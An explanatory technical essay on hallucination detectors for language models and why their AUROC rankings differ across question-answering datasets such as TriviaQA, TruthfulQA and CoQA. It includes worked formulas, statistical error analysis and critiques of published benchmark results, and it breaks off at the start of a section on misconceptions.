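# Why hallucination detectors rank differently across question-answering datasets

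## Detectors, datasets and the score that ranks them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. This procedure doesn't check whether the answer is true, and models often give fluent but wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that is meant to be higher when the answer is a hallucination, so that a person or program can hold back the highest-scoring answers or check them first.

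Researchers rank detectors by running them on question-answering datasets, and the rankings differ from one dataset to another. A detector that leads on trivia can be mediocre on questions about popular misconceptions or questions in another language. Most of the causes are interactions between what a detector computes and what a dataset contains, so explaining the differences takes some knowledge of both.

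The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of failure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, write of failures of "faithfulness and factuality", and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, make the same distinction. An answer is false when it conflicts with the facts, as when a model places the 1948 Winter Olympics in Norway (they took place in Switzerland). An answer is unsupported when the model was given a passage to work from and the passage does not back up the answer.

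An answer can be true without being supported by the passage the model was given. Suppose a short passage on China's Zhou dynasty gives the dynasty's dates but doesn't mention its successor. If the model is asked which dynasty followed and answers "the Qin", the answer is correct but unsupported. If a model repeats a mistake from its passage, the answer is supported but false. Here, a hallucination is an answer that, taken as a whole, is false or is not supported by a passage it should rest on. Some researchers label single sentences or individual facts instead, but whole-answer labels remain the most common, according to *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests 16 detectors using one shared procedure.

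### One question through the pipeline

The trivia dataset TriviaQA includes the question "Who was the next British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", which *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) prints as an example of its prompts. The experimenter sends the model the instruction "Answer the question concisely", followed by the question. The right answer is Henry Campbell-Bannerman. Suppose the model answers "Herbert Asquith", who was the next prime minister after Campbell-Bannerman.

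That is the answer the detector scores. Some detectors also need other answers to compare, so the experimenter asks the same question several more times with some randomness switched on. A setting called the temperature controls the randomness. The higher it is, the more often the model picks a less probable token. Du and colleagues draw ten extra samples at a temperature of 0.5, while Li and colleagues draw five at 1.0. Suppose the five samples here are Asquith three times, Campbell-Bannerman once and David Lloyd George once.

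Next a grader labels the main answer using a reference answer that a person wrote or approved, which the detector doesn't have. Du and colleagues use BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar two texts are, and count an answer as correct when its similarity to the reference exceeds 0.5. Li and colleagues give the language model GPT-4o-mini the question, any passage, the acceptable answers and any known wrong ones, and it labels the answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Abstentions, such as "I don't know", then drop out of the comparison. A grader that works correctly labels "Asquith" a hallucination. Graders also make mistakes, but the experiment treats all their labels as accurate.

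The detector computes its score without access to the label. One answer's score isn't enough to judge the detector, so the experimenter repeats the procedure for hundreds or thousands of questions and checks whether the hallucinated answers tended to score higher than the correct ones.

### What each detector computes

The simplest detector, stated confidence, sends the question and the proposed answer back to the model and asks for a number expressing how sure it is. In the version that Li and colleagues run, the number lies between 0 and 1, and the detector's score is one minus that number. A reply with no usable number counts as 0.5.

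Self-evaluation asks the model whether the proposed answer is true or false. The detector's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the reply "True". This method needs that probability as well as the text, though Li and colleagues use the written reply when no probability is available.

Likelihood detectors skip the second question and use the probabilities from the first. The best known is perplexity. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

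$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

If "Herbert Asquith" splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, its perplexity is about 1.84. If every token had probability 1, the perplexity would be 1, the minimum. The probability of a whole sequence shrinks with each token added, so without the division by $T$, long answers would look doubtful merely because they are long. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this division assumes uncertainty does not depend on length. That is sometimes roughly right, but where the reference answers are short, as in TriviaQA, a longer answer may well be less certain.

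Another weakness of perplexity is that it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that splits its probability between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris" gives neither sentence a high probability, even though both state the same fact.

Sampling detectors compare several answers to the same question. The crudest, lexical similarity, measures how many words the samples share. SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the main answer. One version uses a natural language inference model, which is trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each sentence of the main answer, the detector computes the probability that each sample contradicts it, then averages over the samples. In Li and colleagues' implementation, the answer's score is that of the sentence with the highest average.

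Semantic entropy works with meanings instead of sentences. Kuhn and colleagues compute it in three steps. First they sample a set of answers. Then they sort the answers into clusters, putting two answers together only if each implies the other when read along with the question. Finally they add up the probabilities of the answers $s$ within each cluster $c$ and take the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the clusters:

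$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Their example uses the question "What is the capital of France?" If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the three answers form three clusters and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers merge into a cluster of probability 0.9 and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33, while the entropy over the exact wordings stays at 0.94.

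Farquhar and colleagues add a discrete version that doesn't need the model's output probabilities. It uses the share of samples in each cluster as that cluster's probability. For the Balfour question the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.95. If all five samples named Asquith, the entropy would be 0. They used this version for GPT-4, which did not expose its output probabilities at the time, and it performed about as well as the standard version.

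Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model is about a question. The calculation doesn't use the answer being evaluated, so the score would be the same whichever answer the model gave. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores as low as one that is reliably right. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly limit their aim to detecting what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from errors that a model repeats because it learned them.

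The clustering step can also go wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its decisions by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a dataset of conversations. Farquhar and colleagues report a failure on a question about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The clustering treated these as different meanings, so the detector flagged an answer that was fine.

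Probes use a model's internal state, whereas all the detectors so far use its output. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state. Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, on these numbers to predict whether an answer is wrong. A standard example is SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a single output between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell fed it activations from two language models as the models processed true and false statements on six topics. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. They also trained a separate version for each of five layers of the language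 model, since nobody knew beforehand which layer would be most informative. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) repeats the design with the activations of the statement's last token, tries six layers and reports the best layer's results.

Detectors with the same name can be built and trained differently. Li and colleagues train their version of SAPLMA on the model's own graded answers rather than on ready-made statements. They train and test it on answers from the same dataset, using 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Their network also has two hidden layers instead of the original's three. Training on labelled examples from the test dataset gives a probe an advantage that perplexity and semantic entropy don't have.

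Some methods try to use activations without labels, which are expensive to collect. *INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, a sampling detector that works on activations. It represents each sampled answer by one vector of activations and computes the covariance matrix of the vectors, a table of how they vary together. When the samples agree in meaning, the vectors nearly coincide and most of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure spread along its main directions, are close to 0. The score is based on the logarithm of the determinant, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so it is low when the samples agree and rises as they differ more. A small constant added to the matrix keeps the logarithm finite.

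HaloScope needs only one answer per question but a large pile of questions. Du and colleagues collect a model's ungraded answers, take an activation vector $f_i$ for each, subtract the average and find the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ along which the vectors vary most. Each answer then gets the score

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j \,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2,$$

where $\langle f_i, v_j\rangle$ is the length of the answer's vector along direction $v_j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the weight of that direction. Answers above a threshold count provisionally as hallucinations and the rest as correct, and a small classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It is the classifier that scores new answers. The reasoning behind this is that most answers are true and that hallucinations lie farther from the centre, which need not hold on a dataset where the model is mostly wrong. Nor is the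 method quite free of labels. The authors choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold on 100 separate questions, which presumably takes some grading. The version in *OpenHalDet* leans on labels more heavily, using the graded training answers to pick its directions and threshold.

Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need to the model. Black-box detectors use only its text, and gray-box detectors also use its probabilities. White-box detectors use its activations, so they are practical only for someone who runs the model. Drawing repeated samples multiplies the compute required for any of the three.

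| Detector | What it takes from the model | Extra samples | Graded answers for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | No | No |
| Self-evaluation | Probability of "True" | No | No |
| Perplexity | Probability of each token | No | No |
| SelfCheckGPT, lexical similarity | Text | Yes | No |
| Semantic entropy | Text and probabilities; text alone in the discrete version | Yes | No |
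| SAPLMA | Activations | No | Yes |
| EigenScore | Activations of every sample | Yes | No |
| HaloScope | Activations | No | A few, for tuning |

Even the black-box detectors in this table can query the model that wrote the answer. But a social media platform checking text that a user uploaded may not know which model wrote it. For this case, Yang and colleagues built a detector from a second language model, which reads only the question and the answer, generates a weighted list of criteria and scores the answer from 1 to 10. It gave the Olympics answer above a score of 1, with 60% of the weight on factual grounding.

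### AUROC, worked by hand

These scores come on different scales. Perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, while stated confidence stays between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore compare detectors using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector below 0.5 would do better if its ranking were reversed.

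Suppose a detector gives three hallucinations the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each hallucination with each correct answer makes nine pairs. A pair earns 1 point if the hallucination scores higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise.

| | Correct, 0.6 | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
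| Hallucination, 0.6 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Hallucination, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The points total 7.5, and dividing by 9 gives 0.83, which many papers print as 83. Doubling every score would not change this result.

The correct and incorrect answers that AUROC compares nearly always belong to different questions. A detector can therefore get a good AUROC by separating hard questions from easy ones, even if it cannot tell which of two answers to the same question is right. Semantic entropy can only work this way, because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

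Ties are more common than the example suggests. Discrete semantic entropy is exactly 0 whenever all the samples for a question agree. A wrong answer repeated in every sample therefore ties with every correct answer the model gives just as consistently, and each of those pairs counts as half a point, the same as random guessing would score on average.

### Four datasets

An AUROC is always measured on a particular set of questions, and research on detectors repeatedly uses the same four datasets. They had little in common when they were created, and none was designed to test detectors.

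TruthfulQA is the smallest dataset and the most targeted. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, a leading model of the time, and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test in this way. Each question comes with sets of true and false reference answers and a source, but no passage. The model is expected to answer in a full sentence. *TruthfulQA* counts "No comment" and "I don't know" as truthful because neither asserts anything false, whereas the grader instructions in *OpenHalDet* class an explicit "I don't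 know" as an abstention.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from 95,956 questions and answers by quiz enthusiasts, gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They then searched the web and Wikipedia for documents containing the answers, so that the dataset could test reading. Detector studies usually leave the documents out and have the model answer from memory, a setting known as closed-book. The answers are short and mostly names. In a sample of 200, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles and another 4% were numbers.

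In CoQA the model always has a passage. For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired up crowd workers and had one question the other about a short text, such as a children's story, a news report or a school English exam. The dataset has 127,000 questions in some 8,000 conversations. Answers average 2.7 words, and about 20% are just "yes" or "no". In one text, a woman called Jessica is turning 80 and expecting her family. The questioner asks whether she planned to have visitors, then how many, then "Who?", which makes no sense without the two earlier questions. Jessica is a character in a story, so an answer about her can be checked only against the passage.

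Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) built *TyDi QA* to test question answering in languages other than English. They collected 204,000 examples in 11 languages, among them Finnish, Telugu and Kiswahili, without translating any. They showed each question writer the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question that the writer wanted answered and the snippet did not answer. A web search then found a Wikipedia article for the question, and annotators marked the paragraph and the shortest span that answered it, if there was one. Many questions had no answer in the article. A simplified variant called Gold Passage drops those questions and gives the model only the paragraph that holds the answer. Clark and colleagues included a little English "for debugging purposes" and left it out of their average scores.

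| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Passage in detector studies | Typical answer | Full size | Questions in *HaloScope* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Its authors, to elicit misconceptions | None | A sentence | 817 | 817 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz enthusiasts | Usually none | A name | 95,956 | 9,960 |
| CoQA | Crowd workers in conversation | A short text | A few words, often yes or no | 127,000 | 7,983 |
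| TyDi QA (Gold Passage) | People who wanted to know the answer | The paragraph with the answer | A span of the paragraph | 204,000 before simplification | 3,696, all English |

### How the four came to be used together

The last column of the table reflects earlier research that Du and colleagues drew on when they tested HaloScope on these four datasets in 2024. A year earlier, Kuhn and colleagues had evaluated semantic entropy on TriviaQA without documents and on CoQA with its passages, to have one closed-book and one open-book test. They chose question answering partly because checking a short answer against a reference is much easier than having people judge a summary. Zhen Lin and two co-authors then used the same two datasets in a 2023 comparison of uncertainty measures. Du and colleagues reused that paper's selection of questions for both and added TruthfulQA and the English part of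 TyDi QA.

Anyone who proposes a new detector has to show that it beats the old ones, and the easiest way is to test it on the same datasets. Li and colleagues list the datasets used for each of the 16 detectors they cover, and TriviaQA and CoQA appear many times. Researchers also reuse labelling rules. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still labelled answers as faithful when their similarity to the reference exceeded 0.5, and cited *HaloScope* for the practice.

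Nobody in this chain set out to cover the ways in which questions and answers can differ, and some of the datasets are an imperfect fit. One was made for ten languages other than English, and the panel uses only its English portion. The main text of *HaloScope* calls TruthfulQA an open-book dataset, but its appendix correctly lists it among those without a passage. *HaloScope* keeps a quarter of each dataset for testing, so its TruthfulQA results rest on only about 205 questions. *OpenHalDet* is broader, with 17 datasets that include summaries, computer code and mathematics.

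A harder problem is that the four datasets differ in several ways at once. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA differ in the likely kind of error, the length of the answers and the purpose of the questions. Unlike TriviaQA, CoQA gives the model a passage, but it also includes follow-up questions and many that call for a yes or a no. When a detector drops from first place to fifth between two of these datasets, the scores alone cannot show which difference caused the drop.

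## How much the rankings differ, and how much of that is chance

To measure how much a ranking changes between datasets, a researcher has to keep the language model, labelling method and detector code fixed. Li and colleagues do this in OpenHalDet with four main language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. Eight of the 17 datasets test question answering, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and CoQA. The other nine cover tasks ranging from summarization to using software tools. The benchmark omits TyDi QA, but it tests the models beyond English with Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages in many languages.

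For each model and dataset, Li and colleagues generated and labelled the answers once, then stored them with the extra samples, token probabilities and activations. They tested every detector on the same answers and labels. Their results have 17 rows per model because SelfCheckGPT appears in two versions. One uses the natural language inference model described above, and the other uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are.

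### How far the order moves

With Llama-3.1-8B, a different detector comes first on each of four datasets: the inference version of SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA, the BERTScore version on Belebele, and two probes, PRISM on CoQA and MIND on TruthfulQA. Across all 17 datasets, seven detectors lead or share the lead at least once. PRISM leads most often, on seven datasets. The table gives the places of nine detectors out of 17.

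| Detector, with Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | CoQA | TruthfulQA | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (inference) | 1 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| SAPLMA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Self-evaluation | 6 | 6 | 13 | 17 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | 7 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Stated confidence | 9 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| EigenScore | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Semantic entropy | 14 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| HaloScope | 17 | 14 | 10 | 8 |

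Self-evaluation falls the furthest. Its AUROC is 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on Belebele, where it is no better than guessing.

Spearman's rank correlation condenses such a comparison into one number. For each of $n$ detectors, take the difference $d_i$ between its places in the two orderings. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Between TriviaQA and CoQA, the inference version of SelfCheckGPT moves the most, dropping six places for a squared difference of 36. All 17 squared differences add up to 64, which gives a correlation of 0.92. Li and colleagues do not report these correlations, but they can be calculated from the published AUROCs.

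| Rank correlation with TriviaQA | CoQA | TruthfulQA | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

CoQA's ranking is the closest to TriviaQA's for all four models, even though CoQA supplies a passage and TriviaQA here does not. The ranking on TruthfulQA, which draws out errors that models repeat with confidence, agrees less well. For Belebele, the correlation is about 0.5 for three models and 0.23 for the fourth, so the single low value is weak evidence. Correlations based on 17 rows are also imprecise. Two unrelated orderings of 17 items would produce a value above 0.48 or below −0.48 about one time in twenty.

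Changing the language model can reorder the detectors as much as changing the dataset. On TriviaQA, the correlation between the detector rankings for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B is 0.63. The correlation between the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA rankings for Llama-3.1-8B is about the same.

Grouping the detectors by how much access to the model they need does not produce a stable order either. With Llama-3.2-3B, the black-box, gray-box and white-box groups all average 0.66. Within the white-box group, MIND averages 0.75 and CCS averages 0.57. CCS is a probe trained without labels to classify a statement and its negation oppositely.

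### Opposite results on the same dataset

Rankings can also reverse between research groups using the same dataset. In *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) got 0.79 for HaloScope and 0.60 for SAPLMA on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues got 0.61 for HaloScope and 0.86 for SAPLMA.

Two other papers help locate the cause. *HARP* (2025) tests HaloScope on a close relative of Song's model. *PARALLAX* (2026) tests both detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model that Li and colleagues used for a smaller set of experiments. The table adds TriviaQA where the papers cover it.

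| Source | Language model | HaloScope, TruthfulQA | HaloScope, TriviaQA | SAPLMA, TruthfulQA | SAPLMA, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| *HARP* | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| *PARALLAX* | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.51 | – | 0.75 | – |

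The TriviaQA results suggest that the reversal has little to do with TruthfulQA. Song's version of SAPLMA is weak on both datasets, and so is Li's version of HaloScope. The two teams seem to have tested rather different detectors under the same names.

The original HaloScope and the OpenHalDet version have documented differences. Du and colleagues' original uses the activations of the answer's last token, from a layer chosen using validation questions. The OpenHalDet version averages the activations over the answer's tokens and by default takes them from the final layer. With Llama-2-7b-chat, the original worked best on TruthfulQA with layers from roughly the 8th to the 14th of 32. Adding up the scores from all layers, instead of choosing one, lowered its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.66. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also finds that middle layers are best for a simple probe: the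 12th to 14th in Llama-3.1-8B and the 18th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The final layer cannot be the whole explanation, because SAPLMA also uses it in OpenHalDet and does well. But SAPLMA learns from labelled answers, so it can use whatever part of the activations separates right answers from wrong ones. HaloScope uses only the directions in which the activations vary most, and in the final layer these may have little to do with truth. Hostility to HaloScope is an unlikely explanation, since two of its three authors also co-wrote OpenHalDet.

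The gap in SAPLMA's scores is harder to explain. The OpenHalDet version has the advantage of training on the dataset it is tested on, whereas Song and colleagues do not describe how they trained theirs. The labels also differ. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each answer independently and experts settle the disagreements, while Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with reference answers.

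Song and colleagues may also not have measured some of their figures themselves. Six of their baseline AUROCs for Llama-2-7B-chat have counterparts in the HaloScope paper by Du and colleagues, and five of these match to the hundredth of a percentage point. Du and colleagues labelled answers with BLEURT and used a different decoding method, so independent experiments would be unlikely to match so closely. The most likely explanation is that Song and colleagues copied the numbers. If so, their Llama-2 comparison is between a HaloScope score and a SAPLMA score that are based on different labels. Copying would not explain the Qwen2.5 results, because Du and colleagues never tested that model.

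### How precise an AUROC is

A different random selection of questions would have produced a slightly different AUROC. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the size of this sampling error. If the AUROC is $A$ and the test contains $n_h$ hallucinations and $n_c$ correct answers, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_h-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_h\, n_c}},$$

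with

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random hallucinations both score higher than the same correct answer, and $Q_2$ approximates the probability that one hallucination scores higher than two random correct answers.

With 80 answers of each kind, about the size of TruthfulQA tests, an AUROC of 0.75 gives a $Q_1$ of 0.6, a $Q_2$ of 0.643 and a standard error of 0.039. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.675 to 0.825.

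The 80 hallucinations and 80 correct answers make 6,400 pairs, but these pairs are not independent, so the interval is wider than that number might suggest. One correct answer that gets a high score by chance can put up to 80 pairs in the wrong order. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about a seventh as large.

The width of the interval also depends on the balance between hallucinations and correct answers. If only 20 of the 160 answers are hallucinations, the interval widens to ±0.13. Detectors are therefore hard to compare when the model answers nearly every question correctly.

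Li and colleagues estimate the same error by bootstrapping. They draw a new test set from the old one at random, with replacement, so that some answers appear twice and others not at all. They keep the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers fixed. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the AUROCs. These are some of their results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Dataset | Test answers | SAPLMA | Perplexity |
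|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,964 | 0.83 (0.81–0.84) | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 996 | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) | 0.56 (0.46–0.64) |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 140 | 0.71 (0.60–0.82) | 0.65 (0.52–0.77) |
| HumanEval (programming tasks) | 33 | 0.78 (0.56–0.94) | 0.53 (0.30–0.77) |

SAPLMA and perplexity are level on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA leads by 0.19 and the two intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain that lead. Its lead on HumanEval is larger, at 0.25, but was measured on only 33 answers and could easily be due to chance.

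Sampling error matters most among the top-ranked detectors. With Llama-3.1-8B, the four best detectors score between 0.910 and 0.920 on TriviaQA, and the four best on TruthfulQA score between 0.759 and 0.773. On either dataset, a slightly different set of questions could put any of the four first. The TruthfulQA results do support a coarser distinction between the top four, which are all probes fitted on labelled answers from that dataset, and the next detector, which scores about 0.05 lower.

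It is possible to estimate roughly how much sampling error lowers the rank correlations. For Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, the 17 AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.083, and a typical standard error is 0.043. If the true order on TruthfulQA were exactly the order on TriviaQA, noise of this size would reduce the expected correlation from 1 to about

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{0.043^2}{0.083^2}} \approx 0.86.$$

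The observed value is 0.45. The estimate treats the detectors' errors as independent, which probably overstates the effect of chance, because a lucky set of questions tends to raise many detectors' scores together without changing their order. Chance therefore explains a minor part of the disagreement between these two datasets.

The bootstrap leaves out other kinds of chance because, as Li and colleagues point out, they did not generate the answers again, relabel them, refit the probes or draw new samples, and they ran everything with a single random seed. Scores from small runs can also be unstable. To measure how much computing the detectors need, they ran them on at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which left about 20 for testing. SAR, a sampling detector that gives more weight to samples that resemble the others, averaged 0.85 in this small run and 0.70 on the full datasets.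 SAPLMA averaged 0.58 in the small run and 0.72 on the full datasets. SAPLMA may have scored lower in the small run because it had far fewer examples to learn from. SAR has nothing to train, so its higher score there probably comes from which questions landed in the test.

### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

Comparing two detectors' separate intervals is an imprecise way to decide which is better. If the intervals do not overlap, the difference is probably real, but it can also be real when they do overlap. *PARALLAX* describes its leading methods on TruthfulQA as statistically indistinguishable because their intervals overlap substantially. That conclusion is reasonable given scores of 0.75 for SAPLMA and 0.73 for a detector called DRIFT, but overlap alone would not establish it.

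A paired bootstrap tests whether chance could explain the gap between two detectors' AUROCs. The experimenter draws a random set of test answers with replacement, keeping both detectors' scores for each answer, then computes both AUROCs and subtracts one from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance in the choice of answers is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

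Pairing helps because an unusually easy set of answers tends to raise both AUROCs, and subtraction removes the shared part. Suppose each detector has a standard error of 0.039 and the correlation between their errors is $r$. The standard error of the difference is

$$0.039 \times \sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

When two detectors' errors are unrelated, the gap between them has to exceed about 0.11 to be significant at the 5% level. When their errors have a correlation of 0.8, a gap of 0.05 is enough. So a TruthfulQA test with 160 answers can sometimes detect a gap of 0.05 between two similar detectors, but hardly ever a gap of 0.02.

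Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) used this method in *FlashAttention with Statistics* to test whether measurements of a model's attention improve detectors based on its activations. (Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the current one.) They compared F1 scores, which measure performance at a fixed threshold, instead of AUROCs. They drew 100,000 resamples, each made up of whole groups of related answers, because answers about the same passage are not independent.

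Volodichev and colleagues also applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Without a correction, someone who tests 20 useless changes at the 5% level should expect one of them to look significant, and a table of 17 detectors contains 136 possible pairs. After the correction, a gain of 0.035 on the HaluBench benchmark was still significant but a gain of 0.044 on the RAGTruth benchmark was not, so a gain's size alone does not show whether it is real.

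In a separate experiment, the same researchers tested detectors on six domains with 138 to 166 answers each. The 95% intervals for AUROC were typically ±0.09, and papers on detectors often report improvements smaller than that.

### Irregularities in the OpenHalDet results

The HotpotQA results for Qwen3-8B appear to rest on very few answers. All 17 AUROCs are rounded multiples of 1/64 or 1/128. For example, 0.9688 is 62/64 and 0.7266 is 93/128. Since a tied pair counts as half a point, this pattern suggests 64 pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer, which could come from eight of each or from four of one kind and 16 of the other. The same reasoning works on HumanEval, where the test size is known. The values for Llama-3.2-3B fit 230 pairs, or 10 times 23, and 10 plus 23 is the stated total of 33.

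Li and colleagues do not give the HotpotQA test size for Qwen3-8B, so the estimate of about 16 to 20 answers is an inference. The test for another model had 996. With so few answers for Qwen3-8B, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 would be about ±0.25, which would explain some strange rankings. CCS ranks third for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA with 0.83, although it scores 0.53 on the same dataset with Llama-3.2-3B. MIND, one of the best detectors overall, scores 0.58 for Qwen3-8B.

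No AUROC in the main results of Li and colleagues is below 0.50. Detectors that carry no information should score below 0.50 about half the time, and some detectors in other papers do. Nine of the 88 values in the main results of Du and colleagues are below 0.50, and *HARP* reports 0.305 for perplexity on TyDi QA. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they use the full test set to choose the direction of each detector's scores, reversing them if high scores go with correct answers.

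Such a reversal needs the test labels, which nobody has when a detector is in use. It also makes bad detectors look better than they are. On a balanced test of 154 answers, a detector with no information would have an average AUROC of about 0.54 after the reversal, and with only eight answers of each kind the average would be about 0.62. A detector that is systematically wrong gains even more. Reversing the perplexity score in *HARP* would raise its AUROC to 0.695, just above HaloScope's 0.690 on the same data. *PARALLAX* describes a variance-based detector that ranks answers in the wrong direction on TruthfulQA because the model states myths with confidence. Its AUROC there is 0.27, which becomes 0.73 when the scores are reversed.

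The reversal also affects the rank correlations. With Llama-3.1-8B, seven detectors score between 0.50 and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. The published results do not show which of them Li and colleagues reversed, so the order of these seven means little.

On nine of the 17 datasets, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and CoQA, HaloScope's AUROC is identical to the hundredth of a percentage point for the two main Llama models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The two models give different answers and have different activations, so the matches are not credible as coincidence. Probably one model's results were reported for both, and at least one of the two sets is wrong. HaloScope's low scores with the Qwen models and Llama-3.3-70B do not depend on this error.

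The last irregularity involves length-normalised entropy (LN-entropy), a detector meant to average the model's uncertainty over several sampled answers. With Qwen3-8B, its AUROC equals perplexity's on 13 of the 17 datasets. When the sampled answers' probabilities are unavailable, the OpenHalDet code falls back on the average negative log-probability of the main answer's tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that number, so both scores rank the answers in the same order and have the same AUROC. The code probably used this fallback on those 13 datasets, which would make LN-entropy and perplexity effectively the same detector there.

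Neither duplication changes the overall pattern. Without HaloScope, the correlations with TriviaQA for Llama-3.1-8B are 0.92 for CoQA, 0.67 for TruthfulQA and 0.27 for Belebele. Without LN-entropy, the correlations for Qwen3-8B are 0.74, 0.36 and 0.49, in the same order.

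## Misconceptions: errors the model repeats with confidence

Detectors probably rank differently on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA partly because TruthfulQA's questions draw out misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text tends to give the same wrong answer every time.

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats across samples with high confidence, whereas a confabulation changes from sample to sample. As an example of confabulation, Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C in some samples but names it as KRAS G12D in others.

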